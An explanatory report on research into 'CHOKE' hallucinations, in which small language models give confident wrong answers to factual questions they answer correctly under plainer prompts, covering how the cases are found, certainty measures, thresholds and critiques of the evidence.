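# CHOKE: confident wrong answers from language models that know the right one

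## What is a CHOKE hallucination, and why would an uncertainty detector miss it?

A CHOKE hallucination is a wrong answer that a language model gives with high certainty to a question it can answer correctly. "Hallucination" usually means false output from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Here it means an answer to a short factual question that doesn't match the reference answer in a dataset. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) coined the name CHOKE, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence", in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*.

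Researchers asked Mistral, a small open model from the French company of the same name, what to call a random change in the genetics of a small population. Over repeated tries, it consistently gave the right answer, "genetic drift". The researchers then put a few friendly sentences before the question, in the voice of a child who was "working on a big school project" and wanted help with the tricky parts. These sentences had nothing to do with genetics, but Mistral now answered "mutation". That is wrong because a mutation is a change in an organism's DNA, while drift is a chance shift in how common gene variants are across a population.

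The model gave its wrong answer a probability of 0.49, more than it gave any of the thousands of alternatives, and almost all the further answers that the researchers sampled meant the same thing. In a starker case from the same list, Llama-Instruct, a Meta model tuned to follow instructions, had correctly answered that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride. When the school-project text came before the question, it answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98.

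A case counts as CHOKE if the model gives the right answer in all six test generations under a plain prompt, it gives a wrong answer under the altered prompt, and its certainty in that wrong answer is above a cut-off.

### From token probabilities to a withheld answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A token *i* with score *z*ᵢ gets the probability

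*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. It can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling).

Certainty, in this research, is a number read off that process. The simplest version is the probability of the first token of the answer. A second version takes the gap between the two most probable tokens, so that 0.49 on one and, say, 0.30 on the runner-up would give a certainty of 0.19. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, works on whole answers instead. It samples several, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how spread out the groups are. Ten samples that all amount to "genetic drift" form a single group and give an entropy near zero, which means high certainty. Ten unrelated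 answers give a high entropy. (One could also just ask the model how sure it is, but Simhi and colleagues note that such self-reports are often unreliable.)

A detector built on one of these scores withholds any answer that scores below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, an answer scoring 0.7 goes through, but for one scoring 0.3 the user sees "I don't know" or nothing. Researchers call this abstention. It relies on the idea that a model short of knowledge tends to spread its probability over many candidate answers, so low certainty is a sign of ignorance. There is good evidence that this is true on average. Simhi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which abstaining on low-certainty questions reduced hallucinations and withheld few correct answers. But hallucinations that score above the threshold still reach the user.

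### Calibration and discrimination

People use "the model's confidence is reliable" to mean two different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its rate of correct answers. If a model gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.8, and 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident.

Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer has the higher score in five of them. The AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is that fraction, about 0.83 here (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss). A model that gave every answer a score of 0.8 and was right 80% of the time would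 have perfect calibration but no discrimination.

Neither property rules out confident mistakes. In the example just given, the wrong answer at 0.7 passes a threshold of 0.5 despite a respectable AUROC. Simhi and colleagues criticize the AUROC for this reason. It measures average ranking, so it can be high even when some hallucinations have confidence scores near the top of the scale. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers at a confidence of 0.95 still gets 50 of them wrong, and all 50 pass any threshold below 0.95.

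So we should expect a few wrong answers given with high certainty even when the uncertainty score is good. The more specific claim about CHOKE is that some of these errors occur on questions the same model reliably gets right under a plainer prompt.

### Four kinds of wrong answer

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up whose title is short for "Hallucinations Along Certainty and Knowledge Axes", sorts hallucinations by both certainty and knowledge and names each combination.

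| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the answer** | Certainty Misalignment (the same thing as CHOKE) | Hesitation |
| **Model does not know the answer** | Uninformed Guess | Informed Hedging |

"Knows" here describes behavior and does not imply that the model believes anything or is aware of what it has stored. A model knows an answer if it gives that answer every time under the plain prompt, and does not know it if it never does. Simhi and colleagues set aside questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

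In principle, a certainty threshold can catch the errors in the right-hand column. It misses everything in the left-hand column, including uninformed guesses, and a user who receives a confident falsehood will hardly care which row it came from. So why does the definition of CHOKE exclude the bottom row?

When a model has never produced the right answer to a question, a confident error may simply reflect what it learned in training. Training text contains mistakes and half-truths, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out. A model trained on many pages that call Sydney the capital of Australia might put a high probability on Sydney, and its certainty would accurately reflect that faulty text. Other researchers had already reported high-certainty hallucinations in 2025, but Simhi and colleagues argue in *HACK* that those cases may come from incorrect or incomplete knowledge. Restricting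 the search to questions the model can answer removes most of the doubt about whether it had the right knowledge.

CHOKE includes only confident errors in cases where the model knows the right answer, so the number of CHOKE cases does not show how many false answers a certainty threshold lets through in total.

The split also matters in practice, because missing knowledge has to come from outside, for instance from a search engine, whereas knowledge the model already holds may only need a better prompt. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, the earlier paper that supplied the test for knowledge, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) took prompts that had led to wrong answers and added an instruction at the start, asking for answers that were "entirely factual and precise, regardless of any issues in the text". They tried this on 500 hallucinations of each type for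 every model and dataset. Where the model knew the answer, the instruction recovered it in 9% to 51% of cases, depending on the model, the dataset and the original prompt. Where the model did not know, it helped in 0.8% to 3.2%.

The instruction itself probably has no special effect. Some of the original prompts had already asked for factual and precise answers and still produced errors. After one such request, Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean. Other wordings of the repair also worked about as well. Changing the prompt a second time seems to matter more than what the change is, which is a first hint of how much these answers depend on the text around the question.

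### Certainty under one prompt, knowledge under another

Let *x* be the plain prompt and *x*′ the same question with the school-project text in front. We know the model knows the answer from its behavior under *x*, but the certainty score is measured under *x*′. The two prompts give different probability distributions because the softmax computes probabilities from scores that depend on every token in the prompt.

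Some invented numbers make the consequence easier to see.

| First token of | Probability under *x* | Probability under *x*′ |
|---|---|---|
| "genetic drift" | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| "mutation" | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Under *x* the right answer leads by eight to one. Under *x*′ the wrong one leads by fifteen to one. In terms of the underlying scores, the gap between the two tokens has gone from about +2.1 to about −2.7, and the added text alone could do that if it raised one score and lowered the other. (In the actual experiments the prompts differ a little more than this, since the plain one contains three worked examples and the altered one contains one.)

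A detector with a threshold of 0.5 passes the answer in both columns. It can use only *x*′, the prompt the user typed, so the score would be 0.90 whether the model reliably produced "genetic drift" under a plainer wording or never produced it under any prompt. The score measures how strongly this prompt favors this answer, not whether the model would give the same answer to a different prompt.

Sampling more answers is unlikely to expose the error, because every sample starts from *x*′, which contains the same text that moved the probability. If "mutation" has a probability of 0.90, it will appear in nine of ten samples on average, and all ten will agree about a third of the time. For "hydrogen gas", at 0.98, all ten would agree about four times in five. Semantic entropy is low in both cases, so the detector treats the answer as reliable.

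By contrast, a model that doesn't know the answer may give a different one each time. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a model asked three times for one person's birthday gave three different wrong dates. Such scattered answers produce high entropy, so a detector is likely to withhold them. Sampling is a sensible test when a model has no settled answer, but it is much less useful when the prompt has led the model to settle on the wrong one.

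This account shows where the failure occurs but not why a child's school project would lead the model to favor "mutation" over "genetic drift". Homework-like text may make the more familiar biology word more probable, but that is a guess. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues leave the causes to future research.

### Where the idea and its names came from

CHOKE draws on two lines of research. The first uses uncertainty to detect hallucinations, and includes semantic entropy and abstention methods. The second separates errors a model makes because it lacks the required knowledge from errors it makes despite having it. In their 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues labeled these HK− and HK+, respectively, and criticized most detection research for mixing the two. They did not sort the HK+ errors by certainty, so work on CHOKE in 2025 measured certainty on those errors to see how many scored high.

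In 2021 Owain Evans and colleagues drew a related distinction between untruthful answers, which are false, and dishonest ones, which depart from the model's internal "beliefs". *HACK* places its cases under "dishonest" hallucinations. The quotation marks matter because the tests show only that a model gave different answers under different prompts, which is not evidence of an intent to deceive.

The first version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, subtitled "High-Certainty Hallucinations in LLMs", appeared in February 2025. It documented the problem but offered no remedy. Simhi and colleagues revised the paper in August and published it in November in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to one of the main conferences on language processing. The subtitle now included the knowledge condition: "LLMs Hallucinate with Certainty Despite Knowing the Answer". The published version also proposes a remedy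 based on a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

*HACK* came out in October 2025, between the revision and the conference. Its ten authors include all five from *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, and it combines the 2024 work on knowledge with the 2025 work on certainty. It also renames CHOKE to Certainty Misalignment, or CM. Google Research lists closely matching work under the title *Systematization, Analysis, and Mitigation of LLMs Hallucinations*, with the abbreviation CC. *HACK* continues the original team's work and uses the same two question sets and three model families, so its agreement with the earlier paper should not count as an independent replication. The three names refer to the same cases, so this report uses CHOKE for all of them from here on.

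## How are such cases found, and how common are they?

To look for CHOKE cases, Simhi and colleagues needed questions with short answers that a program could check. They used two public datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions (one asks for the national animal of Greenland), and Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google. The models had to answer from what they had learned in training.

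The main models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, all from 2024. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The researchers also tested a version of each that its developer had tuned to follow instructions, and a Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters.

### Testing what a model knows

Each question goes to the model six times, after three worked examples that show the format. One of the six answers comes from greedy decoding and five come from sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature is a number τ that divides every score before the softmax:

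*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/τ).

A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely. At 0.5, it squares the odds between two tokens, so two to one becomes four to one. Each answer can be at most five tokens long and counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. The question counts as known if all six answers match.

The known questions that pass this test are mostly ones where the right answer has a clear, though not necessarily overwhelming, lead. Suppose that at the normal temperature of 1 the right answer has a probability of 0.8 and a single rival has the other 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the right answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all five samples will be right about 74% of the time. If the split at temperature 1 is 0.6 to 0.4, all five will be right only about 16% of the time.

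In *HACK*, the three base models (the versions without instruction tuning) passed 65% to 67% of TriviaQA questions and 31% to 35% of Natural Questions. They failed all six times on 29% to 32% of TriviaQA and 60% to 64% of Natural Questions. The share in between was never more than 6%. The low temperature probably explains some of this divide, since the samples tend to repeat the greedy answer.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, work in the opposite direction, starting from a question that a model gets wrong and looking for a paraphrase, an instruction or a sampling setting that produces the right answer. They call the error a semantic illusion if they find one, and a confabulation if they find none and the model never expresses doubt. The labels become fairly stable at about ten paraphrases.

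Kim and colleagues count a model as knowing an answer if it gets it right once, whereas CHOKE requires six correct answers out of six. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of 30 paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%, so most of these questions would probably fail the CHOKE test for knowledge. Kim and colleagues also count an answer as confident whenever its wording expresses no doubt, whatever its probability, so their counts can't be used to estimate how common CHOKE is.

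### Changing the prompt

The next step is to ask the known questions again with extra text in front. This time the prompt has one worked example, and the model gives a single greedy answer of up to ten tokens. If that answer doesn't contain the reference answer, the case is a candidate for a hallucination despite knowledge.

The first version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* used two such texts. The child setting is the school-project request from the "genetic drift" example. The Alice-Bob setting describes two students taking a hard test that they only need to pass. It includes deliberate spelling mistakes, as in "It is better to guss then to not answer at all".

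An exact match can wrongly reject a correct answer that the model phrased differently. The researchers therefore removed candidates that contained a synonym of the reference answer, shared most of its word stems or differed from it by only a couple of letters. These and similar filters removed 10% to 45% of the candidates. Such strict filters will have removed some real errors too, but the aim at that stage was to show that CHOKE exists.

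Neither text looks much like an ordinary request, and the Alice-Bob story is close to a request for wrong answers. For *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues added a "realistic" setting with 56 prompts in seven groups. Some imitate requests for help from real chat logs. Others follow common advice on writing prompts, with instructions such as "Do not speculate or include information you're unsure about." In a small study, human raters found these prompts neutral.

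The table gives the share of known questions that each base model then got wrong.

| | TriviaQA, realistic | TriviaQA, Alice-Bob | Natural Questions, realistic | Natural Questions, Alice-Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 3.7% | 4.2% | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 5.2% | 6.2% | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 12.3% |

The realistic prompts produced 74% to 88% as many errors as the Alice-Bob story, so the story's pressure and typos account for only a small part of the effect.

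The cause of the errors is less clear. Some may come from the drop in worked examples, from three to one, rather than from the added text. In the published abstract of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues call the change "a seemingly trivial perturbation" and say it can happen in real-world settings. The error rates under the realistic prompts support this, although the researchers chose those prompts themselves.

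### Measuring certainty

The last step is to compute the three certainty scores for the wrong answer. Let *p*₁ be the probability of the most probable token at the start of the answer, and *p*₂ that of the runner-up, both under the altered prompt. The first two measures are

probability = *p*₁

probability difference = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

Higher values mean more certainty. The program skips opening words such as "The answer is", which carry no information about the model's choice. It uses only the first token of the answer, because Simhi and colleagues observed that later tokens often have high probabilities whether or not the answer is right. Once a model has written "J.K.", for example, "Rowling" is almost certain to follow.

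For semantic entropy, the researchers sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and used a second language model to do the grouping. If there are *K* groups *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, and *p*(*c*ᵢ) is the probability of group *i* under the altered prompt, the formula in both papers is

SE ≈ −(1/*K*) Σᵢ log *p*(*c*ᵢ).

One group with a probability of 1 gives an entropy of 0, the most certain result. Two equally likely groups give 0.69, and ten give 2.30.

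This formula gives every group the same weight, whereas the usual definition of entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, weights each group by its probability. The two give the same result when the groups are equally probable. But if nine answers in ten mean the same thing, the formula as printed gives 1.20, which would mean more uncertainty than an even split, while the usual one gives 0.33. The papers report some very low values (0.14 for Mistral's "mutation"), so their software probably used the usual version.

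### Choosing the cut-off

All three measures are continuous, so "certain" needs a cut-off. Simhi and colleagues chose the one that makes the fewest mistakes in separating right answers from wrong ones. Let *H* be the set of hallucinations, *F* the set of factually correct answers and *C* the certainty score. Then

*T*\* = argminₜ [ Σᵢ **1**(*C*(*H*ᵢ) > *t*) + Σⱼ **1**(*C*(*F*ⱼ) < *t*) ].

The symbol **1**(…) equals one if the condition inside it holds and zero otherwise. The first sum therefore counts hallucinations above the cut-off, and the second counts correct answers below it. "Argmin" picks the value of *t* that makes the total smallest. (Semantic entropy runs the other way, so its sign has to be flipped first.)

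Suppose five hallucinations score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and five correct answers score 0.45, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95.

| Cut-off | Hallucinations above it | Correct answers below it | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.42 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The best cut-off is anywhere between 0.4 and 0.45, but it still classes one of the five hallucinations, the one at 0.9, as certain. Catching that one too would require a cut-off above 0.9, which would discard four of the five correct answers. The basic difficulty with CHOKE is that a threshold strict enough to catch the confident errors also withholds many correct answers.

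The result also depends on how many right and wrong answers go into the calculation. In the first version's child setting on TriviaQA, Mistral gave 691 wrong answers to known questions and 18,916 right ones. A cut-off that discarded 4% of the right answers would make 757 mistakes, more than the 691 made by letting every hallucination through. The formula would therefore give a low cut-off, and many hallucinations would count as certain simply because they were rare.

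Simhi and colleagues saw this happen in early trials and switched to equal numbers of hallucinations and correct answers, which raises the threshold and reduces the count of CHOKE cases. This choice works against their hypothesis, which makes the results more convincing. But a company that wanted to keep nearly all its correct answers would set a lower threshold and let through more confident errors than these figures suggest.

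The researchers fit the cut-off separately for each comparison, so "certain" is relative to the model's usual scores. For Mistral in the child setting on TriviaQA, the cut-off on the probability measure was 0.5.

### What share of the errors is certain?

In that setting, about 20% of Mistral's hallucinations scored above the cut-off. Across the models, prompts and measures in the first version, the share ranged from 10% to 40%. In *HACK*, which averaged over the seven groups of realistic prompts, it ranged from 9% to 43%. These are percentages of hallucinations despite knowledge, not of all questions.

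The results for Mistral show how much the share varies with the dataset and the measure.

| Measure | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, tuned | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 17.6% | 22.4% | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| **Probability difference** | 18.1% | 21.8% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| **Semantic entropy** | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 31.2% |

For the base model, semantic entropy classes far fewer errors as certain than the other two measures do. It can detect doubt that the first token alone doesn't show. When Simhi and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5, more hallucinations counted as certain under this measure, as expected, because samples agree more often at a lower temperature. Rewording the child's request made little difference to Mistral's results on Natural Questions.

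So no single figure in the 9% to 43% range is the true rate. Still, the researchers found some confident errors with every model and every measure, even when they moved the cut-off.

### Rates per known question

Neither paper reports how often a model gives a confident wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly, but multiplying two numbers from *HACK* gives a rough estimate. Under realistic prompts, Mistral got 4.9% of known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 17.6% of such errors were certain by the probability measure, for an estimate of about 0.9% of known questions. For Natural Questions, the figures are 9.2% and 39.6%, which gives about 3.6%.

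Of 1,000 TriviaQA questions that Mistral knows, it would get about 49 wrong after the extra text, 9 of them with high certainty. On Natural Questions, it would get about 92 wrong, 36 of them with high certainty. When certainty is measured by semantic entropy, the high-certainty errors drop to about 6 on TriviaQA and 18 on Natural Questions.

These are approximations because the error rate covers ten realistic prompts, while the certain share covers all 56. The first version allows a check with both numbers from the same prompt. In the child setting on TriviaQA, Mistral got 691 of 19,607 known questions wrong, or 3.5%. About a fifth of those errors were certain, so Mistral made certain errors on about 0.7% of the questions it knew. This is close to the other estimate, even though the prompt was different and the filters were stricter.

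CHOKE is a small part of what these models get wrong. For each CHOKE case on either dataset, there are nearly 60 questions that Mistral never answered correctly in the knowledge test. But each rate covers only one kind of prompt, and different prompts cause different errors. When Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of settings, only 29% to 47% of the questions that failed in at least one setting failed in both. If two prompts each cause errors on 9% of known questions and the overlap is 40%, about 13% of known questions will fail under at least one of them.

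These findings don't show how often such cases occur in everyday use. *HACK* lists as a main limitation that the researchers induced the errors, so naturally occurring hallucinations may have other triggers. A count based on real users' questions would measure the everyday rate better than any set of prompts written for an experiment.

### Instruction tuning and model size

Simhi and colleagues conclude that tuning models to follow instructions makes the problem worse, which matters because most people use tuned models. In the child setting, about 20% of the base Mistral's hallucinations had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the tuned version's had a probability of 0.9 or more.

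That large shift would matter a lot to anyone who used the same fixed threshold for both models. But tuning can also raise the scores of correct answers, which raises the best threshold too. The Mistral table accounts for this, and its results are mixed. After tuning, the certain share rose on TriviaQA under all three measures. On Natural Questions, it rose when measured by semantic entropy but fell under the other two measures, dropping from 39.6% to 28.7% for probability.

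The researchers describe the tuned models as less calibrated. High confidence scores on wrong answers suggest this, but establishing it also requires the scores on correct answers.

The tuned models differ more clearly from the base models in how often they make errors. From the counts in the first version, the base models got 2.1% to 3.6% of known TriviaQA questions wrong in the child setting, and the tuned models got 5.3% to 7.5% wrong. On Natural Questions, the base models got 5.8% to 10.7% wrong and the tuned models 9.5% to 16.9%. Every tuned model did worse than its base version, though the prompts were not identical, since the tuned models received them as a conversation. If the share of errors made with certainty stays about the same, confident errors become more frequent too.

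The evidence on model size comes from comparing Gemma 2 27B with the 9B version. The larger model's hallucinations had similar certainty scores, in some cases slightly higher. Simhi and colleagues suggested in the first version that the problem may grow with size. In *HACK* they say only that it also exists in larger models, which is about as much as a single comparison can support. The comparison also covers only how certain the errors were, so a larger model could still make fewer of them.

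### Newer models

No known study has repeated the full procedure on models from 2025 or 2026, so all these CHOKE rates describe small models from 2024. However, related evidence suggests that newer and much larger models still make mistakes about facts they can state correctly.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models 2,925 descriptions of scientists, each with two names to choose from. Each description fits both people except for one fact that rules out one of them. One describes a theoretical physicist with several honors who never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, and the names are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. The researchers also asked the models, in separate conversations, whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had. A model that answers both questions correctly has the facts it needs to pick Witten.

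The table shows how often the models chose the wrong scientist despite answering both factual questions correctly. Each model ran in two settings, one with little or no reasoning before its answer and one with more.

| | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 19.0% | 2.6% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 34.5% | 6.0% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 2.0% | 2.6% |

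More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini also helped write the questions, so its low rates should be treated with some caution. Even the best results include errors on about one question in 40 or 50.

Some of these errors came with high stated confidence. When Hu and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence, GPT-5.2 with more reasoning averaged 81 out of 100 on its wrong answers and 91 on its right ones. DeepSeek without reasoning averaged 85 on both. They also tested semantic entropy on the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models from the CHOKE experiments. On questions where the model knew both facts, the AUROC was 0.518, barely better than chance.

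These error rates aren't CHOKE rates and can't be compared directly with the figures for Mistral. The researchers picked the most confusable pairs out of about 9,000 scientists, which makes the questions unusually hard. A model has to combine two facts instead of recalling one, and a guess would be right half the time. The test for knowledge is also weaker, because a model that guessed on both yes-or-no questions would pass a quarter of the time. The researchers set no cut-off for certainty, so the results don't show what share of the newer models' errors would count as certain.

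## Are they a distinct kind of error, or noise and wrong labels?

In the published abstract of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues call CHOKE cases "fundamentally distinct from other hallucinations". But the cases may just be noise. Certainty scores are imperfect, so a few errors in any large set will score high. If CHOKE is only those few, the questions that produce it will differ each time the prompt changes. Some of the cases may also be correct answers that the dataset marks as wrong.

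### Do the same questions come up again?

In the first version, Simhi and colleagues tested the noise explanation by comparing the CHOKE cases from the child setting with those from the Alice-Bob setting. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that two lists share, divided by the number of different items in both lists together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

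If questions 1 to 4 are CHOKE cases under one prompt and questions 3 to 6 are under the other, two of the six questions appear in both lists, so the Jaccard similarity is 33%. Half of each list is also in the other, so Jaccard figures look lower than one might expect.

For Mistral on TriviaQA, the lists of confident errors under the two prompts had a similarity of 28.2% by the probability measure. If the lists are equally long, about 44 of every 100 confident errors under one prompt also appear under the other.

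Some of that overlap would happen anyway, because the two prompts cause errors on many of the same questions. Suppose each prompt causes 500 errors and 280 questions are on both lists. If we pick 100 errors at random from each list, a shared question has a one-in-five chance of being picked each time, so about 11 questions will appear in both samples, a similarity of 6%. The researchers ran this kind of comparison on the real data with a permutation test, using 10,000 random subsets of hallucinations as large as the CHOKE lists. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the random subsets had an average similarity of 5.1%, and almost none came near the CHOKE lists' 28.2%.

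The result held for all six models and all three measures, though it was sometimes weaker. With semantic entropy, the base Llama's overlap on Natural Questions was only 7.1%, compared with 3.0% at random.

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues repeated the test on every pair of their seven groups of realistic prompts. On Natural Questions, the average overlap of CHOKE cases by the probability measure ranged from 25.7% to 40.6% across the models, compared with 5.1% to 13.6% for random subsets. Some pairs contain very similar prompts, such as "Could you help me with some tricky question?" and "Would you mind helping me with a question that's a bit tricky?", which probably raises the averages. The overlap also varied widely between pairs (31.7%, plus or minus 16.6 points, for the tuned Gemma).

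So high certainty does not fall on errors at random, but that alone does not show that high-certainty errors are a distinct kind. The two settings use the same model and questions, and differ only in the text before the question. If some questions tend to produce higher certainty scores whatever the prompt, many of the same questions will rank near the top in both settings.

### The least certain errors recur too

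If a stable ranking explains the overlap, the bottom of the ranking should also be stable. We can check this using an appendix to the first version, where Simhi and colleagues took as many of the lowest-probability hallucinations as there were CHOKE cases and computed their overlap between the child and Alice-Bob settings. The table gives the results for TriviaQA.

| | Random subsets | Least certain errors | CHOKE cases |
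|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | 3.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% |
| **Mistral** | 5.1% | 22.6% | 28.2% |
| **Gemma** | 3.5% | 18.9% | 23.0% |
| **Llama, tuned** | 7.3% | 10.4% | 19.4% |
| **Mistral, tuned** | 8.0% | 14.4% | 36.5% |
| **Gemma, tuned** | 8.1% | 19.4% | 35.7% |

For the base Mistral model, CHOKE cases overlap by 23 points more than random subsets do, but the least certain errors account for 17 of those points. By this estimate, a stable ranking explains about three quarters of the extra overlap. Across the base models and both datasets, the share is between 60% and 85%.

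The results for tuned models support the researchers' claim more strongly. The same calculation gives 21% to 45%, and CHOKE cases overlap 1.7 to 2.5 times as much as the least certain errors. CHOKE cases overlap more in all twelve comparisons, so confident errors seem more stable than hesitant ones, though only slightly in base models. This evidence comes from one pair of prompts and one measure of certainty, and *HACK* reprints the same figures.

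A second appendix table covers only questions that the model got wrong under both prompts. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the overlap of CHOKE cases rises to 51.9%, against 10.0% at random. So when both prompts cause an error, a high score under one usually goes with a high score under the other. The test doesn't check whether the two wrong answers match, though, so a model that said "mutation" under one prompt and "natural selection" under the other would still count as consistent.

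The researchers also found that CHOKE answers start with shorter tokens than low-certainty errors do, and they don't know why. This might be because a short token can begin many different answers, so its probability combines the probabilities of several candidates. But the pattern also appears when they measure certainty with semantic entropy, which uses whole answers, so this can't be the full explanation.

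The evidence fits the view that these errors are the confident end of a continuous scale as well as it fits the view that they are a distinct type. The cut-off *T*\* is the point that best separates wrong answers from right ones, and its definition doesn't involve a gap between confident and hesitant errors. The extra stability of the confident errors still needs an explanation, and wrong labels are one possibility.

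### Are the wrong answers wrong?

The first version lists one CHOKE example for each model, all from Natural Questions in the child setting.

| | Question | Reference answer | Answer counted as wrong | First-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma** | Measure of the number of different species in an area | biodiversity | species richness | 0.31 |
| **Llama** | Who wrote the song "It's the Climb" | alexander | Miley Cyrus | 0.42 |
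| **Mistral** | Random change in the genetics of a small population | genetic drift | mutation | 0.49 |
| **Gemma, tuned** | Who played the mom on *Lost in Space* | June Lockhart | Molly Parker | 0.89 |
| **Llama, tuned** | Gas given off by concentrated hydrochloric acid | hydrogen chloride | hydrogen gas | 0.98 |
| **Mistral, tuned** | Publisher of the third Harry Potter book | Scholastic Inc | J.K. Rowling | 0.99 |

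Four of these are real errors. Miley Cyrus sang "The Climb", but Jessi Alexander and Jon Mabe wrote it. Rowling wrote the Harry Potter book but didn't publish it.

The other two answers are defensible. One question asks for the term for the number of species in an area, which ecologists call species richness. Biodiversity is broader and also covers variety within species and among ecosystems, so Gemma's answer, though labeled a hallucination, is better than the reference answer. The other question asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. June Lockhart played her in the 1960s series and Molly Parker in the 2018 Netflix remake, and the question could refer to either version.

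The researchers chose these six examples to show what CHOKE looks like, so the two errors matter, even though two out of six is not an estimate of the overall error rate. The Harry Potter question has a similar weakness, because Bloomsbury published the book in Britain. A model that switched from "Scholastic" to "Bloomsbury" would also have been wrongly counted as hallucinating.

The confident errors are likely to include some correct answers that were mislabeled as wrong, because correct answers tend to have higher certainty scores and a bad label doesn't change the model's probabilities. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 apparent hallucinations are really correct, and that 80% of correct answers pass the certainty cut-off, compared with 20% of real errors. Then 40 mislabeled answers and 190 real errors would pass, so the mislabeled share would rise from 5% of the original set to 17% of the CHOKE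 cases.

Consistency across prompts can't rule out wrong labels, because a question keeps the same label when the prompt changes. If Gemma answers "species richness" after both the child's request and the Alice-Bob story, that counts as evidence for CHOKE even if the label is wrong. Wrong labels could also help explain why the overlap is higher when the model is more confident.

Simhi and colleagues tried to remove false hallucinations with strict filters. Those filters can recognize a rewording of the reference answer but not a different correct answer, so they would not match "Molly Parker" with "June Lockhart". *HACK* also dropped Natural Questions items with more than one listed answer, which removes known ambiguities but leaves any that the dataset's creators missed.

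The most direct evidence on mislabeling is a manual check in *HACK*, where Simhi and colleagues examined 40 randomly chosen hallucinations. In one of them (2.5%), the exact-match rule had rejected an essentially correct answer. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 13%. Using the same invented pass rates as before, about 9% of CHOKE cases would be mislabeled if the rate among all errors were 2.5%, and 37% if it were 13%.

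The check also did not select answers by certainty, so it is weak evidence about the high-certainty ones, where wrong labels are likely to collect. Its purpose was to validate exact matching by checking how far the model's answers differed from the reference answers. Someone doing such a check would count "Molly Parker" as a real hallucination unless they looked up the casts.

Another result from *HACK* suggests that bad labels are not the main source of errors on known questions. When two models both knew the answers, the questions they got wrong overlapped by only 9% to 16%. A bad label is the same for every model, so if bad labels caused most of the errors, the models would probably fail on more of the same questions. The overlap was measured on errors at all levels of certainty, so it can't show how many of the confident errors are real.

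### How certain is "certain"?

The three base models in the list gave their wrong answers first-token probabilities of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49. Someone who thinks an answer has a 31% chance of being right is not certain of it in the everyday sense. An error at that level isn't evidence of bad calibration either, because a well-calibrated model would be wrong on about 69 of every 100 answers it gave a probability of 0.31.

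The label "certain" also depends on the dataset. "Mutation", with a probability of 0.49, would have fallen just below Mistral's cut-off of 0.5 for TriviaQA. "Certain" fits the tuned models much better, with probabilities of 0.89, 0.98 and 0.99, and these models are closer to the ones most people use.

Semantic entropy, by contrast, was zero for the base models' answers "species richness" and "Miley Cyrus", which means that all the samples for each fell into one group. If the first token of "species richness" has a probability of 0.31, the chance that ten samples all begin with it is less than one in 100,000. Some of the samples must have begun differently and still been grouped as having the same meaning. They may have been other wordings of "species richness", or they may have included the reference answer, "biodiversity", in which case the reference answer and the supposed hallucination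 were counted as equivalent.

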